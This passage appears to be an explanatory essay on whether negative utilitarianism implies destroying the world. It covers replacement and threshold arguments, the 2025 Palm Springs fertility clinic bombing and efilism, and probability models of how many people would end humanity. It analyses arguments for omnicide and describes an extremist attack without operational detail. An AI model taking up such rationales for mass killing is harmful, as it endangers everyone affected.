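In each case, the theory implies that the killing would be right. Knutsson concludes that elimination arguments are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism, so they are no reason to prefer the traditional theory. His point is about consistency, and he is not defending mass killing. He complains that academics have kept citing Smart's argument but have barely mentioned the replacement argument since 1984, when the philosopher Dale Jamieson reported that it had led many to reject traditional utilitarianism.

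J. J. C. Smart suggested that a traditional utilitarian could become a world-exploder only by sharing the pessimism of Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought life was mostly misery. Knutsson answers that a traditional utilitarian could become one even if everyone alive now were happy, as long as total well-being over the whole future was negative. In replacement cases, nobody ever has to be miserable.

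Suboptimal Paradise is probably the most disturbing of the five, because it involves killing contented people for a small gain that none of them will enjoy. Negative utilitarianism would also permit the killing if the replacements never suffer either, because killing the people and sparing them would both leave zero suffering.

### Is traditional utilitarianism better off?

Defenders of traditional utilitarianism can reply that it at least treats the loss of a happy world as a loss. Ord argues that most of us want humanity to continue because we see something positive in it, and a strict negative utilitarian can't say this. He imagines a joyful utopia, free of suffering, that is about to lose almost all its happiness and keep only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. A strict negative utilitarian would be indifferent to the change. Ord adds that negative utilitarianism has troubling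 implications even when no one has a doomsday weapon. It implies that your mother's death would be wonderful for her, and that the best healthcare system is usually the one that saves the fewest lives.

These are serious objections, and a traditional utilitarian who thinks most lives are worth living faces nothing as damaging as the ones about everyday deaths. But they concern how little negative utilitarianism values happiness, which is separate from the complaint about violence. Ord could therefore be right to reject the theory even if Knutsson is right that the world destruction argument is a poor way to choose between it and traditional utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) also criticised Ord's essay for making strong claims with too few caveats, such as the claim that no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists several who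 have called themselves negative utilitarians of some sort, though many of them hold milder versions.

Another reply is that replacement is much less likely than extinction to become the best option in real life, because extinction requires only a weapon, while replacement also requires a way to create better beings. Knutsson doubts that this makes much difference. He thinks killing everyone with nuclear weapons or pathogens would be extremely hard, and that the most likely cause of extinction is an AI with at least human-level abilities, which might spread through space and create vast numbers of sentient beings. A negative utilitarian would have reason to fear that outcome, while a traditional utilitarian might welcome it if the beings were happy. He thinks the two kinds of killing are about equally likely to become optimal, but says he has not settled the question.

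Replacement does face an extra obstacle, because someone who can create happier beings may be able to do so without killing anyone. In the worked example, if the ruler could put the new beings on another planet and leave humanity alone, happiness would be 2,500 and suffering 250, for a total of 2,250, compared with 1,350 from replacement. A traditional utilitarian would therefore favour killing only if the two populations competed for the same resources or humans threatened the newcomers. A negative utilitarian has a peaceful alternative only if somebody can abolish suffering altogether. In this respect, traditional utilitarianism does seem less open to the objection that it requires killing everyone, although the obstacle does not arise in Suboptimal Earth, which stipulates that the killing produces a greater total.

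Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher, discussed replacement with Knutsson in an online exchange. Shulman rejects it mainly because he is not a utilitarian and cares about terms that different parties could accept. He thought it would be absurd for someone who controlled billions of galaxies not to leave even one to the beings who already exist. He also argued that utilitarians should bind themselves not to attack others, because they would gain more from trade than from conflict. Knutsson responded with the case of a totalitarian leader too powerful to need anyone's cooperation. Shulman thought that even this leader would have practical reasons for restraint, such as what the decision might indicate about how similar leaders elsewhere would behave. But he accepted that one could stipulate those reasons away, and that the leader would then commit atrocities. He took this as a reason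 for everyone else to keep such people from power, and thought it applied even more strongly to negative utilitarians, since on their theory nobody's life contains any intrinsic good.

Traditional and negative utilitarians both have reasons to compromise, but the traditional utilitarian would give up much less by doing so. A traditional utilitarian who left humanity one galaxy out of a billion would sacrifice about a billionth of the happiness available. A negative utilitarian who spared the same galaxy might be leaving behind all the suffering that remained in the universe.

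Knutsson thinks negative utilitarians have the better excuse for killing. People accept some killing that prevents worse things, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder a bystander. Almost nobody thinks it acceptable to kill someone to make room for a happier person. The contrast is real, but the analogies only weakly support causing extinction. The animal is usually beyond help and the would-be murderer is threatening someone, whereas anyone who destroyed the world would kill billions of people who threaten nobody and mostly want to live.

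Knutsson's deeper defence is that positive well-being doesn't exist. He says his own best moments have brought relief and sometimes excitement, but never a feeling above neutral. If this were true of everyone, the happiness column in the worked example would contain only zeros, and a traditional utilitarian would have to choose extinction too. Few people would accept this account of their own lives, and Knutsson concedes that the disagreement comes down to fundamental judgements and that he is unsure what more to say about them.

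Some utilitarians reply that good people should cultivate such a firm aversion to killing that they would never consider ending the world. This is sensible advice, but it changes only how people should make decisions. The killing would still be the right act under either theory whenever it had the best results.

Knutsson has shown that a traditional utilitarian can't dismiss negative utilitarianism just by saying that it would sometimes require killing everyone. His claim that the two theories are equally vulnerable to this objection is harder to accept. Under the traditional theory, leaving a mostly happy humanity alone is often the best option, while under negative utilitarianism doing so is never as good as a painless end to all sentient life.

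### Lexical thresholds

Negative utilitarians can also change their theory. The smallest change is to let happiness decide between outcomes with equal suffering, which makes it wrong to wipe out a perfectly happy world for no reason. Ord calls this the lexical version, because suffering has absolute priority, as the first letter of a word does in a dictionary. This change hardly helps with the world destruction argument, because the duty to destroy the perfect world returns as soon as one inhabitant pricks a thumb.

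A lexical *threshold* view avoids this by saying that happiness can make up for minor suffering but not for the worst kinds. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that such a view follows from assumptions many people would accept. The first is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. The second is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any group of happy ones. He also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "better than" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice don't change the ranking of the options.

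The proof has two stages. Let *T* be one tortured life and *L* a slightly bad one.

1. A single *T* is worse than any number of *L*s. Suppose it were at least as good as some number *k* of them. Then *m* tortured lives would be at least as good as *m* × *k* slightly bad ones, for any *m*, which contradicts the assumption about tortured lives.
2. Take any existing population and any group of happy lives. For some number *n*, adding the happy lives together with *n* *L*s makes things worse. Since one *T* is worse than *n* *L*s, adding the happy lives together with one *T* makes things worse still. No amount of happiness for others can therefore make up for one tortured life.

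This view allows a paradise with headaches to continue. It still seems to favour extinction in the actual world, because more people will almost certainly live tortured lives if humanity survives. Mogensen gives two reasons why this objection is weaker here than against strict negative utilitarianism. First, the threshold might be so extreme that we can't be sure anyone will ever reach it. Second, the view ranks outcomes but does not specify what anyone ought to do, so a person could accept it and still think it wrong to cause extinction.

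A threshold extreme enough to avoid this conclusion would make the view almost irrelevant if even the terrible torture people have already suffered fell below it. Requiring a large number of tortured lives instead of one doesn't help much. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 future people. If the limit were ten billion tortured lives, each person's chance of such a life would have to be below one in a billion billion to keep the expected number under the limit.

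Ord raises a different problem, using a long series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If agony is infinitely worse than a pinprick, there must be a jump somewhere, either between two pains that feel almost the same, when one more person gets a pinprick, or in the value of happiness.

Mogensen doesn't endorse the threshold view and treats its implications for extinction as a reason to reconsider the assumptions. But rejecting them also leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. Rejecting the assumption about tortured lives probably means accepting that ten billion lives of constant agony are better than some huge number of lives that are almost worth living. Denying that slightly bad lives can outweigh happy ones means accepting that some lives are so good that creating them would justify creating any number of slightly bad ones.

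### Extra weight, rights and preferences

Giving suffering a fixed extra weight avoids the duty to destroy humanity if the weight is low enough, as in the worked example. Ord objects that happiness and suffering have no obvious common unit, so it is unclear what "twice as important" means. If the unit is how much something contributes to a person's well-being, the theory can forbid choices that are good for everyone. Suppose each person would accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. If suffering has a weight of 3, the trade is worth 10 − (3 × 5) = −5, so the theory forbids it.

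Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, avoids this by applying the weight only between people. Individuals may trade their own suffering against their own happiness, but a very bad life counts for more than a very good one. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a choice between two outcomes. In one, everybody has a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person endures a century of torture and everybody else feels nothing. A strict negative utilitarian must choose the torture if the population is large enough, because the pinpricks add up, while Contestabile's version sensibly favours the bliss. But if enough people have terrible lives, the weighted total for the world can still be negative, and extinction would again be an improvement.

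For this reason, Contestabile notes, some philosophers add human rights as a side-constraint, a limit on what anyone may do even to bring about the best outcome. The Center for Reducing Suffering also points out that a person can give priority to suffering and still hold values that forbid destroying the world. Adding such a constraint is the simplest way to block the duty, but the resulting theory is no longer purely utilitarian, because it forbids an act that would leave the least suffering. A traditional utilitarian could add the same constraint to rule out replacement.

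A right not to be killed also doesn't make extinction bad. If an asteroid were about to kill everyone painlessly, the right would give nobody a reason to deflect it, since nobody would be violating the right. And if the right can be overridden when enough is at stake, it might not rule out destroying the world to prevent the suffering of all future generations, which is about as much as could ever be at stake.

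Preference-based versions aim to minimise thwarted preferences. Most people strongly want to go on living, so even painless murder is bad because it thwarts some of their most important preferences. It is less clear that this rules out destroying the world, since future generations would have thwarted preferences too, and over thousands of years these could outnumber the ones thwarted by the killing. The theory also has to count a preference as thwarted when its owner is dead and never knew.

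### Häyry's need-based version

Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to block the duty by counting two needs, the need not to suffer and the need to run one's own life. On this view, frustrating someone's autonomy is as bad as making them suffer, even if it causes no suffering. Häyry also adds a deferral clause. If an act would frustrate some people's needs less but others' more, people must settle the matter through a wider ethical inquiry rather than by negative utilitarianism.

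Häyry tests the theory by imagining a Big Red Button that would make humankind disappear instantly. He argues that continued existence frustrates people's needs, but that humankind can collectively choose to accept this, so nobody has a duty to press the button. In his view, people who disagree may end their own lives but not anyone else's. If all humans freely agreed to die out, doing so would be rational but still not a moral duty. He is also cautious about other animals, because they avoid death and may have something like a will to survive.

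Akerma, in *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"*, thinks the reform is unnecessary because suffering already includes the distress of losing one's autonomy, and a violation matters only if it leaves some conscious being worse off. He imagines a scientist who could use a particle collider to destroy the Earth in a millisecond. He argues that this would harm nobody, since nobody would feel pain or learn that their wishes had been overridden. Akerma admits that this is "grotesquely counterintuitive", because it makes killing one person in a robbery worse than abolishing the human race. He says he would not use the collider himself, partly because he would fear that it might not work.

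Akerma is wrong to say that Häyry limits suffering to physical pain, since Häyry repeatedly mentions anguish as well. They do disagree about whether something can be bad for people who never experience it. Anyone who thinks that a painless murder wrongs its victim, even if nobody ever finds out, has a reason to side with Häyry.

Häyry's solution has a different weakness. Humankind as a whole has never made a choice about its survival, and people who accept life's frustrations can't accept them on behalf of those not yet born. Häyry himself relies on this point when he argues against having children, because parents would impose suffering on someone who had no say. If future people count there, they should also count in deciding whether to press the button. Respecting the autonomy of people alive now would then conflict with preventing the suffering of future people. Under his own rules, Häyry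 would have to defer this conflict to the wider inquiry, so the theory alone could not rule out pressing the button.

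## Do people who think extinction would be a kindness try to cause it?

Almost none of them do. Negative utilitarianism may imply that someone who could painlessly kill everyone should do so, but nobody has the means, and people who prioritize reducing suffering have practical reasons not to seek them. Many also hold other values that rule out killing. The best-known attack linked to ideas of this kind, the bombing of a California fertility clinic in May 2025, killed only the bomber.

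### Practical reasons against trying

Negative utilitarians have to consider that an attempt might fail. An epidemic that killed half of humanity would be agony for the victims, leave the survivors bereaved and probably hungry, and not prevent the suffering of later generations. Failure is also likely because, as Knutsson (2019) notes, anyone who tried to kill everyone would face many obstacles.

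A negative utilitarian who expected a terrible future might accept a high risk of failure, so that risk alone is not a decisive reason against an attempt. If the future would contain 1,000 times as much suffering as a failed attack would cause, an attempt with a better than one in 1,001 chance of success would reduce expected suffering.

This calculation assumes that extinction would reduce suffering overall, and Knutsson gives several reasons to doubt that. If only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals, most of which seem to fare badly, and nobody would be left who might one day help them. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again. Aliens might spread through space and cause more suffering than humans would have. On the other hand, extinction would prevent humans from carrying suffering to other planets. Knutsson does not try to decide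 which considerations outweigh the others. A negative utilitarian who also can't tell whether extinction would reduce suffering has little reason to risk a failed attack.

People who want less suffering also need help from people who don't share their theory. Knutsson, citing the suffering-focused writer Brian Tomasik, says there are strong tactical reasons to compromise with others, partly because people who do so are more likely to achieve at least their most important goals. A campaigner against factory farming can find allies among traditional utilitarians, Christians and people with no moral theory. Anyone caught planning mass murder would lose those allies, and the scandal would probably discredit peaceful people who had defended similar ideas.

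Negative utilitarians might also be wrong about ethics. Few philosophers accept the strict theory, and someone who was 90% sure of it and caused extinction would still be taking a 10% chance of committing the worst crime in history, with nobody left to correct the mistake. A negative utilitarian could answer that waiting also allows suffering that nobody can undo. But if waiting is a mistake, later generations can still change course.

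### Rules against killing

The advice to cultivate a firm aversion to killing comes from indirect utilitarianism, which also gives a more general reason for restraint. Its supporters, such as the philosopher R. M. Hare, think that people usually do better by adopting firm rules and good habits, including a rule against killing, than by applying the utilitarian test case by case. People who calculate make errors, often in their own favour. Others may also sense that someone is open to killing everyone, which would make it hard for that person to win the trust needed to achieve anything else.

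Knutsson doesn't think this answers the world destruction argument, partly because the best dispositions vary from person to person. If killing everyone were ever the best act, it would probably be best for someone, such as a president or dictator, to be prepared to do it. And if people should sometimes weigh the consequences of their acts, they should presumably do so when the stakes are enormous.

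These objections show that indirect utilitarianism fails to defend the theory. They are much less convincing against the advice indirect utilitarianism gives, because people who believe they face such a choice will nearly always be mistaken. If a rule against killing allowed an exception whenever someone thought the stakes were high enough, it would not restrain the people who most need it.

### What if success were certain?

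Suppose someone could be sure that a device would painlessly kill all sentient life on Earth. They would no longer have to worry about the danger of a failed attempt, or about discrediting a cause, since nobody would be left to support it. They would need no one's cooperation afterwards, and no wild animals would be left to suffer.

Even a person who was certain about the device would also have to be certain about the distant future to rule out later suffering. Sentient life might evolve again, although Knutsson notes that a new spacefaring civilisation might not have time to develop before the Earth became uninhabitable. Aliens might also spread suffering to places that humans would have reached first.

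Knutsson describes another reason that would survive. It depends on controversial decision theories under which people should treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose in similar situations. The universe is probably very large and may contain many agents who reason alike but want different things, though nobody knows whether they exist. Under these theories, a negative utilitarian who decided to kill everyone should then think it slightly more likely that other agents are doing things she would abhor, such as creating vast numbers of beings that suffer. One choice is only weak evidence, but if enough agents face high enough stakes, killing everyone might no longer look worthwhile.

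The person could also still be wrong about ethics, because it can be wrong to use a device that works perfectly. The rule against killing is harder to assess, because indirect utilitarians recommend it on the grounds that people misjudge consequences, and this person is assumed not to have misjudged them. But nobody could be in that position outside a thought experiment, and a real person who felt certain of success would probably be deluded.

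Someone who was certain that strict negative utilitarianism is true and that the attempt would succeed would therefore have little reason to hold back, apart from speculation about the far future and distant civilisations. The practical reasons against trying hold mainly because nobody can be that certain. People whose ethics includes a right to life don't depend on those reasons in the same way, since they could refuse even if success were guaranteed.

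### Four positions that people confuse

Coverage of the Palm Springs bombing often ran together several positions that have very different practical consequences.

| Position | Central claim | What supporters think people should do | Attitude to killing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused ethics | Reducing suffering, especially severe suffering, comes first | Help the people and animals who suffer most, and prevent worse suffering in future | Varies; many versions forbid it |
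| Benatar's antinatalism | It is wrong to bring new sentient beings into existence | Choose not to have children | Opposed |
| Promortalism | Death is better than continued life | Accept suicide, and in some versions encourage it | Disputed |
| Efilism | All sentient life should end | Stop procreating; some also favour extermination | Divided |

Suffering-focused ethics is the broadest of these. Knutsson and Vinding use the term for any view that makes reducing suffering a foremost priority, so negative utilitarianism is only one version. Other versions also include rights that protect life and autonomy, or virtues such as patience.

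Knutsson and Vinding also separate judgements about value from judgements about action. They find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake, and they describe empty space as "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful". Yet they point out that someone can believe this and still think it wrong to destroy anything. Death can also be bad on such views, for example if the person would have reduced other people's suffering. Most of the work they recommend is familiar, such as ending factory farming and relieving extreme pain. More unusually, they recommend preventing "s-risks", possible futures with suffering on an astronomical scale.

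The South African philosopher David Benatar defended antinatalism in his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*. He argues that everyone who comes into existence will be harmed, while not creating someone deprives nobody. After the bombing, he explained in The Philosophical Salon why this argument doesn't justify killing. Death is one of the serious harms that await anyone who is born, so it is a reason against murder as well as against having children. Killing people also violates their right to decide for themselves when continued life has become worse than death.

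Benatar would not force his view on anyone. He thinks having children is wrong but that people should have a legal right to do it, which in practice puts him close to the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. He is not a utilitarian of any kind, so the world destruction argument does not apply to him.

Writers disagree about what promortalists believe. In *Murder of the Universe?*, Pozzoli (2025) says that promortalists allow or even promote suicide but oppose harming others. In *Killing for Nothing*, Baumgartner (2025) says that they think it better for sentient beings to die sooner, "whether voluntarily or involuntarily". Both could be right if Pozzoli is describing the acts promortalists permit and Baumgartner is describing the outcomes they prefer. Someone can believe that a stranger would be better off dead and still think that only the stranger may make that choice.

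Efilism, whose name comes from "life" spelled backwards, appeared online in the late 2000s around a few influencers. The best known is Gary Mosher, an American YouTuber who calls himself Inmendham. Efilists disagree about how sentient life should end. According to the Long Beach Post, Mosher teaches that people should choose not to have children, whereas Pozzoli defines efilism by its approval of total extermination. Choosing not to have children could never end all sentient life, because wild animals would go on breeding. Efilists therefore have to settle for less than they want or accept the use of force, at least against animals, which can't consent.

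### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured four other people and damaged nearby buildings. Prosecutors said it destroyed the clinic's building. According to ASIS International's *Explosion Rocks California IVF Clinic in Apparent Extremist Attack*, the clinic was closed for the weekend, and its eggs and embryos were unharmed because it kept them elsewhere. PBS reported that Akil Davis, who led the FBI's Los Angeles office, said Bartkus had tried to livestream the attack and left writings with "nihilistic ideations". The FBI treated the bombing as terrorism.

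Federal prosecutors attributed the attack to a "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology" in the Justice Department's press release *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (4 June 2025). They defined this ideology as the belief that people should not be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. They treated three labels as one ideology, and nothing in their definition concerns killing or extinction.

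The evidence that he wished to end all life comes from a website and an audio recording that appeared to be his, though the FBI had not confirmed this in the first days. In the recording, the speaker said "I'm angry that I exist" and hoped to rid the planet of "the disease of life". Pozzoli reports that he chose the clinic as a symbol of natalism and wanted to get people's attention.

"Nihilistic" is a misleading word for these beliefs. Nihilists think nothing matters morally, while Bartkus apparently thought suffering matters so much that life should end. Benatar makes this point in his reply and adds that even Bartkus rejected nihilism. Baumgartner accepts that efilism is not nihilistic, but still classifies the attack as nihilistic violent extremism because it resembles other recent attacks by misanthropic loners.

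Prosecutors also charged Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state, with providing material support to terrorists. They alleged that he shared Bartkus's views, sent him materials for explosives and stayed at his home for two weeks early in 2025. Authorities said the two men had connected in fringe online forums over their opposition to procreation (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*). Park left for Europe four days after the bombing. Poland detained and deported him, and US agents arrested him when he landed in New York. He died in custody on 24 June, before any court had tested the allegations, and the medical examiner ruled his death a suicide (Kent Reporter, *Kent man charged in fertility clinic bombing died by suicide*).

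The Justice Department also said that records from an AI chat application showed Bartkus researching explosives three days before Park's visit. In its statement, the department did not name the application or say whether the answers helped him.

### How antinatalists and efilists responded

Reddit shut down r/Efilism, a forum with more than 12,000 members, within hours of the bombing, according to The Independent. One of its moderators said in a statement that the philosophy was "explicitly one of non-violence" and that people should make their own reproductive decisions, and expressed hope that the clinic would rebuild. Gizmodo reports that the same statement appeared on r/antinatalism, a much larger forum run by the same moderator.

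Mosher also denounced the attack, according to The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025). But in an older video found by the Long Beach Post, he said that making something extinct meant having to "kill the generation". He added that he was not choosing violence for its own sake but saw it as unavoidable. Pozzoli writes that several prominent efilists have excused or called for violence, often against pregnant women. He also suspects that r/Efilism banned violent speech partly to satisfy Reddit.

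The condemnation from antinatalists is easier to accept than the one from efilism's best-known advocate. Benatar had opposed violence in print long before anyone connected him with a bombing, and his opposition follows from his arguments.

The aftermath gives some support to the prediction that violence discredits a cause. Bartkus wanted to publicise efilism, but efilists lost a forum and Benatar had to explain that his philosophy does not recommend murder. But the extremism researcher Brian Levin told the Long Beach Post that the attack might have brought efilism to a new audience. Someone who cared more about attention than approval might count that as a success.

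### Has a violent actor now adopted negative utilitarianism?

In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote that they had not yet seen any non-state actor explicitly adopt strong negative utilitarianism as a platform. Their definition of a terrorist actor includes individuals, so Bartkus could be a counterexample even if he acted alone. ASIS International and Rise to Peace (2025) both reported that the website linked to the bombing named negative utilitarianism. If Bartkus wrote the website, he may be the first attacker known to have cited the theory.

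He cited negative utilitarianism, but that does not show that he adopted it as his platform. He listed it alongside antinatalism, promortalism and a strict form of veganism, and prosecutors left it out when they described his motive. His reading list contained transcripts of videos attributed to the man who murdered 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. In them, the speaker allegedly supported efilists out of hatred for "life and value" rather than compassion.

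The attack also makes little sense as a way to minimise suffering. It hurt bystanders, and damaging one clinic could prevent very few births. A negative utilitarian could defend it only as publicity, and would have to weigh that publicity against the damage to the cause. Levin thought that Bartkus acted out of suicidal despair and used an obscure ideology to justify it. The evidence fits this reading, but it fits equally with another, in which the ideology gave a suicidal man a reason to attack other people. Because Bartkus died, it is hard to know whether the despair or the ideology came first.

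Kallenborn and Ackerman were concerned with harm to humanity as a whole, which a car bomb outside a closed clinic did not threaten. Their statement needs only a small amendment. An attacker has apparently now cited the theory, but nobody is known to have used it as a plan for killing everyone.

The alleged partnership with Park may be the more worrying part of the case. Kallenborn and Ackerman had no example of a violent group whose shared ideology was based on ending suffering. If the allegations were true, two men who met online through their opposition to procreation then prepared a bombing together.

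## How many people would end humanity if they could?

No one has measured how many people would end humanity if they could. The number is almost certainly above zero, and defensible guesses range from a handful to many thousands. The danger also depends on how many of these people could obtain a suitable weapon.

### The argument from large numbers

With about eight billion people alive, at least a few should have even very unusual wishes. Kallenborn and Ackerman use this reasoning to conclude that somebody almost certainly wants humanity gone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues more generally that for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. He assumes that a randomly selected person has a small but real chance of being willing to cause mass destruction, so by the law of large numbers, a big enough population will contain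 some people who are willing.

The conclusion depends on how small that chance is. The expected number of people with the wish is the population multiplied by the share who have it:

| Share of people with the wish | Expected number among 8 billion | Chance that at least one exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | Practically certain |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | Practically certain |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 55% |
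| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 0.8% |

Someone who thought that only one person in a trillion wanted to end humanity could accept Bostrom's reasoning and still expect to find nobody who did. The best reason to reject such a low figure is that a few people have written that they want everyone dead. If even one of them meant it, the share of people who want this is unlikely to be far below one in ten billion.

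### Whom the "apocalyptic residual" covers

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people this argument predicts, and defines them as actors "who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". Writers on agential risk often borrow the term, but it covers many more people than just omnicidal actors.

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well below extinction. An event qualifies if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in global GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Linkola and Kaczynski would both belong to his "apocalyptic residual", although neither wanted human extinction.

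Members of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" need not want to destroy civilisation. He imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Civilisation would collapse there if several hundred people each destroyed one city, even if none of them wanted to destroy any others. The motives he lists include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion and curiosity about what would happen. An extortionist expects to spend the money afterwards, and someone with a grudge against one city may wish no harm to another.

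Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and could not be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He offers no data for this figure, which he uses in discussing people who would each destroy a city. Fewer people must want everyone dead, so it would be a mistake to quote the figure as an estimate of their number.

He also argues that halving the residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving a residual of 8,000 would then cut the risk by about 8%, since it would help only if the number needed fell between 4,000 and 8,000. On this reasoning, an estimate of the residual can be wrong by a factor of two without changing the risk much,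 though an error of a factor of 1,000 would change it a great deal. Halving the number of people who want to end humanity would reduce the risk more, by roughly half, if one attacker were enough and few of those people could get the weapon.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković warns against treating the residual as a fixed list of people, comparing it to the richest 1%, whose membership changes every year. He suggests that totalitarian governments and ideologies create a significant fraction of its members. His main example is from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which an astrophysicist invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković adds that surveillance intended to catch such people could become oppressive enough to create more of them.

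A novel can't show how often this happens, and most of the real people in the literature on agential risk grew up in democracies, perhaps only because researchers hear less about people in closed societies. Ćirković seems right on the more general point that if social conditions affect the rate, a figure measured in one decade may be wrong in the next.

### Why access matters

Suppose a million people could end humanity, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(10⁶), or about 63%. If only 1,000 people had this ability, with the same individual odds, the yearly chance would be 0.1%. If everyone on Earth had it, someone would almost certainly use it within days.

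In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2017) uses this calculation to model how long civilisation survives. If *E* people have the means to end civilisation and each has a yearly chance *P* of using them, the chance that it lasts *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). The median survival time is roughly 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years, or a little over eight months in the example above.

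Sotos thinks *E*, the number of people who could end civilisation, is currently about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, but expects biotechnology to raise it. To estimate how far, he counted the people who published scientific articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million names, about 180,000 of them on five or more articles. These people could not end civilisation, but their number indicates how many might be able to use a dangerous technique if somebody discovered one.

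His results are sensitive to small changes in access:

- If 10,000 people had the means and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using them per year, the risk would reach 1% in about ten years.
- If a million people had the means, keeping the ten-year risk down to 1% would require a yearly chance below one in a billion for each. Sotos suspects that human nature makes this impossible.
- If the number of holders grew by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years would shrink to about 190.

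The values of *P* are assumptions and cover accidents as well as deliberate use, so they are not estimates of how many people are omnicidal. The model also assumes that the first use always succeeds. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper that does not make this assumption. In it, ten billion people each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a biological agent that kills about half the population. This implies about 1,000 releases in the first year, but the population takes 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000, which Cooper counts as extinction. The likely explanation is that each disaster also kills potential attackers, while the survivors keep having children.

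A yearly chance of use also differs from the share of people who want to end humanity. Suppose that one person in 100 million would use the means, or about 80 people worldwide, and that a million people chosen at random acquire them. The chance that the million include even one of the 80 is only about 1%. But people who want to end humanity might train in the relevant field for that purpose. Sotos points out that if one such person succeeds, the restraint of all the other holders makes no difference. The risk from the same 80 people could therefore be about 1% if they come across the means by chance, or close to certainty if they go looking for them.

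### When people do not act independently

Kallenborn and Ackerman quote Martin Rees's warning about "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine". The 63% figure also assumes independence, meaning that one holder's decision is unrelated to anyone else's, but real people respond to the same events and copy each other.

If the same causes influence many holders at once, at least one use becomes less likely, provided each holder's average chance stays the same. Suppose that nobody would use the means in nine years out of ten, but that in the tenth year a war or a fashionable doctrine raises each holder's chance to one in 100,000. Each holder's average chance is still one in a million per year, but the chance of at least one use in a random year falls from 63% to about 10%. The bad year would be much worse than any year in the original example, because about ten people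 would be ready to act.

Bostrom expects that after one person had destroyed a city, the idea would become familiar everywhere and more people would consider it. Imitation could therefore greatly increase the number of attacks with a weapon that destroys cities, but not with one that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to imitate the first user.

Needing several people to use the means would reduce the number of separate decisions. If it took ten people, a million holders could form only 100,000 teams. If each team were as dangerous as a single holder in the original example, the yearly chance would drop to about 10%. It would probably be lower, because any member could refuse or call the police.

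The formula also treats each holder's chance of acting as independent from year to year, which may be wrong. Under that assumption, the chance that none of a million holders acts in ten years is about 0.005%. But suppose that one person in a million has a lasting wish to end humanity and acts on it at once, while nobody else ever would. A random group of a million then has a 37% chance of containing no such person, and it would remain safe until its membership changed or somebody in it developed the wish.

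Sotos says that replacing a single value of *P* with a range of values around the same average always shortens survival. This is true if holders differ from one another by known amounts, but not if they all share a rate that is uncertain. If that rate is equally likely to be two in a million or zero, the yearly chance of catastrophe with a million holders is about 43%, compared with 63% if the rate is known to be one in a million. The shared uncertainty matters more here because nobody knows the rate.

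### Is there any evidence for a rate?

Torres's 2018 survey of people who had expressed a wish to end humanity or civilisation was meant to supply examples of each type of agent, so it can't be used to estimate how common such people are. If ten people in the survey sincerely wanted human extinction, that would be about one for every 800 million people now alive.

The true figure could easily be much higher because, as Knutsson noted, such a list omits people who keep the wish to themselves. It may also miss people who write in languages the researchers don't read. Many of the best-known cases come from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. If Americans are typical, the worldwide number would be about 25 times the number of American cases. But the figure could also be lower than one in 800 million, since some of the ten may have been joking or showing off.

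Databases of terrorist interest in mass-casualty weapons do not measure how many people would end humanity if they could. Bostrom notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so any such database should include them, but al-Qaeda did not want everyone dead and Aum probably didn't either. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that most terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would not threaten humanity even in extraordinary cases. Such a database would also leave out Eric Harris, who wrote about wanting mankind dead but used propane bombs and guns.

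David Althaus, who researches the long-term risks from malevolent people, was once asked how many omnicidal actors there are and replied that he knew of no quantitative estimates. He said he was less interested in omnicidal actors than in people who would make the long-term future worse if they gained influence, a group he thought was plausibly much larger.

His later research examines that larger group. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates, mainly from surveys about support for ideological violence, that 500 million to one billion people, or roughly 6–12% of humanity, are fanatics. It also reports a survey of 1,084 people about eternal punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents said that we should create hell if it did not exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In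 China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did.

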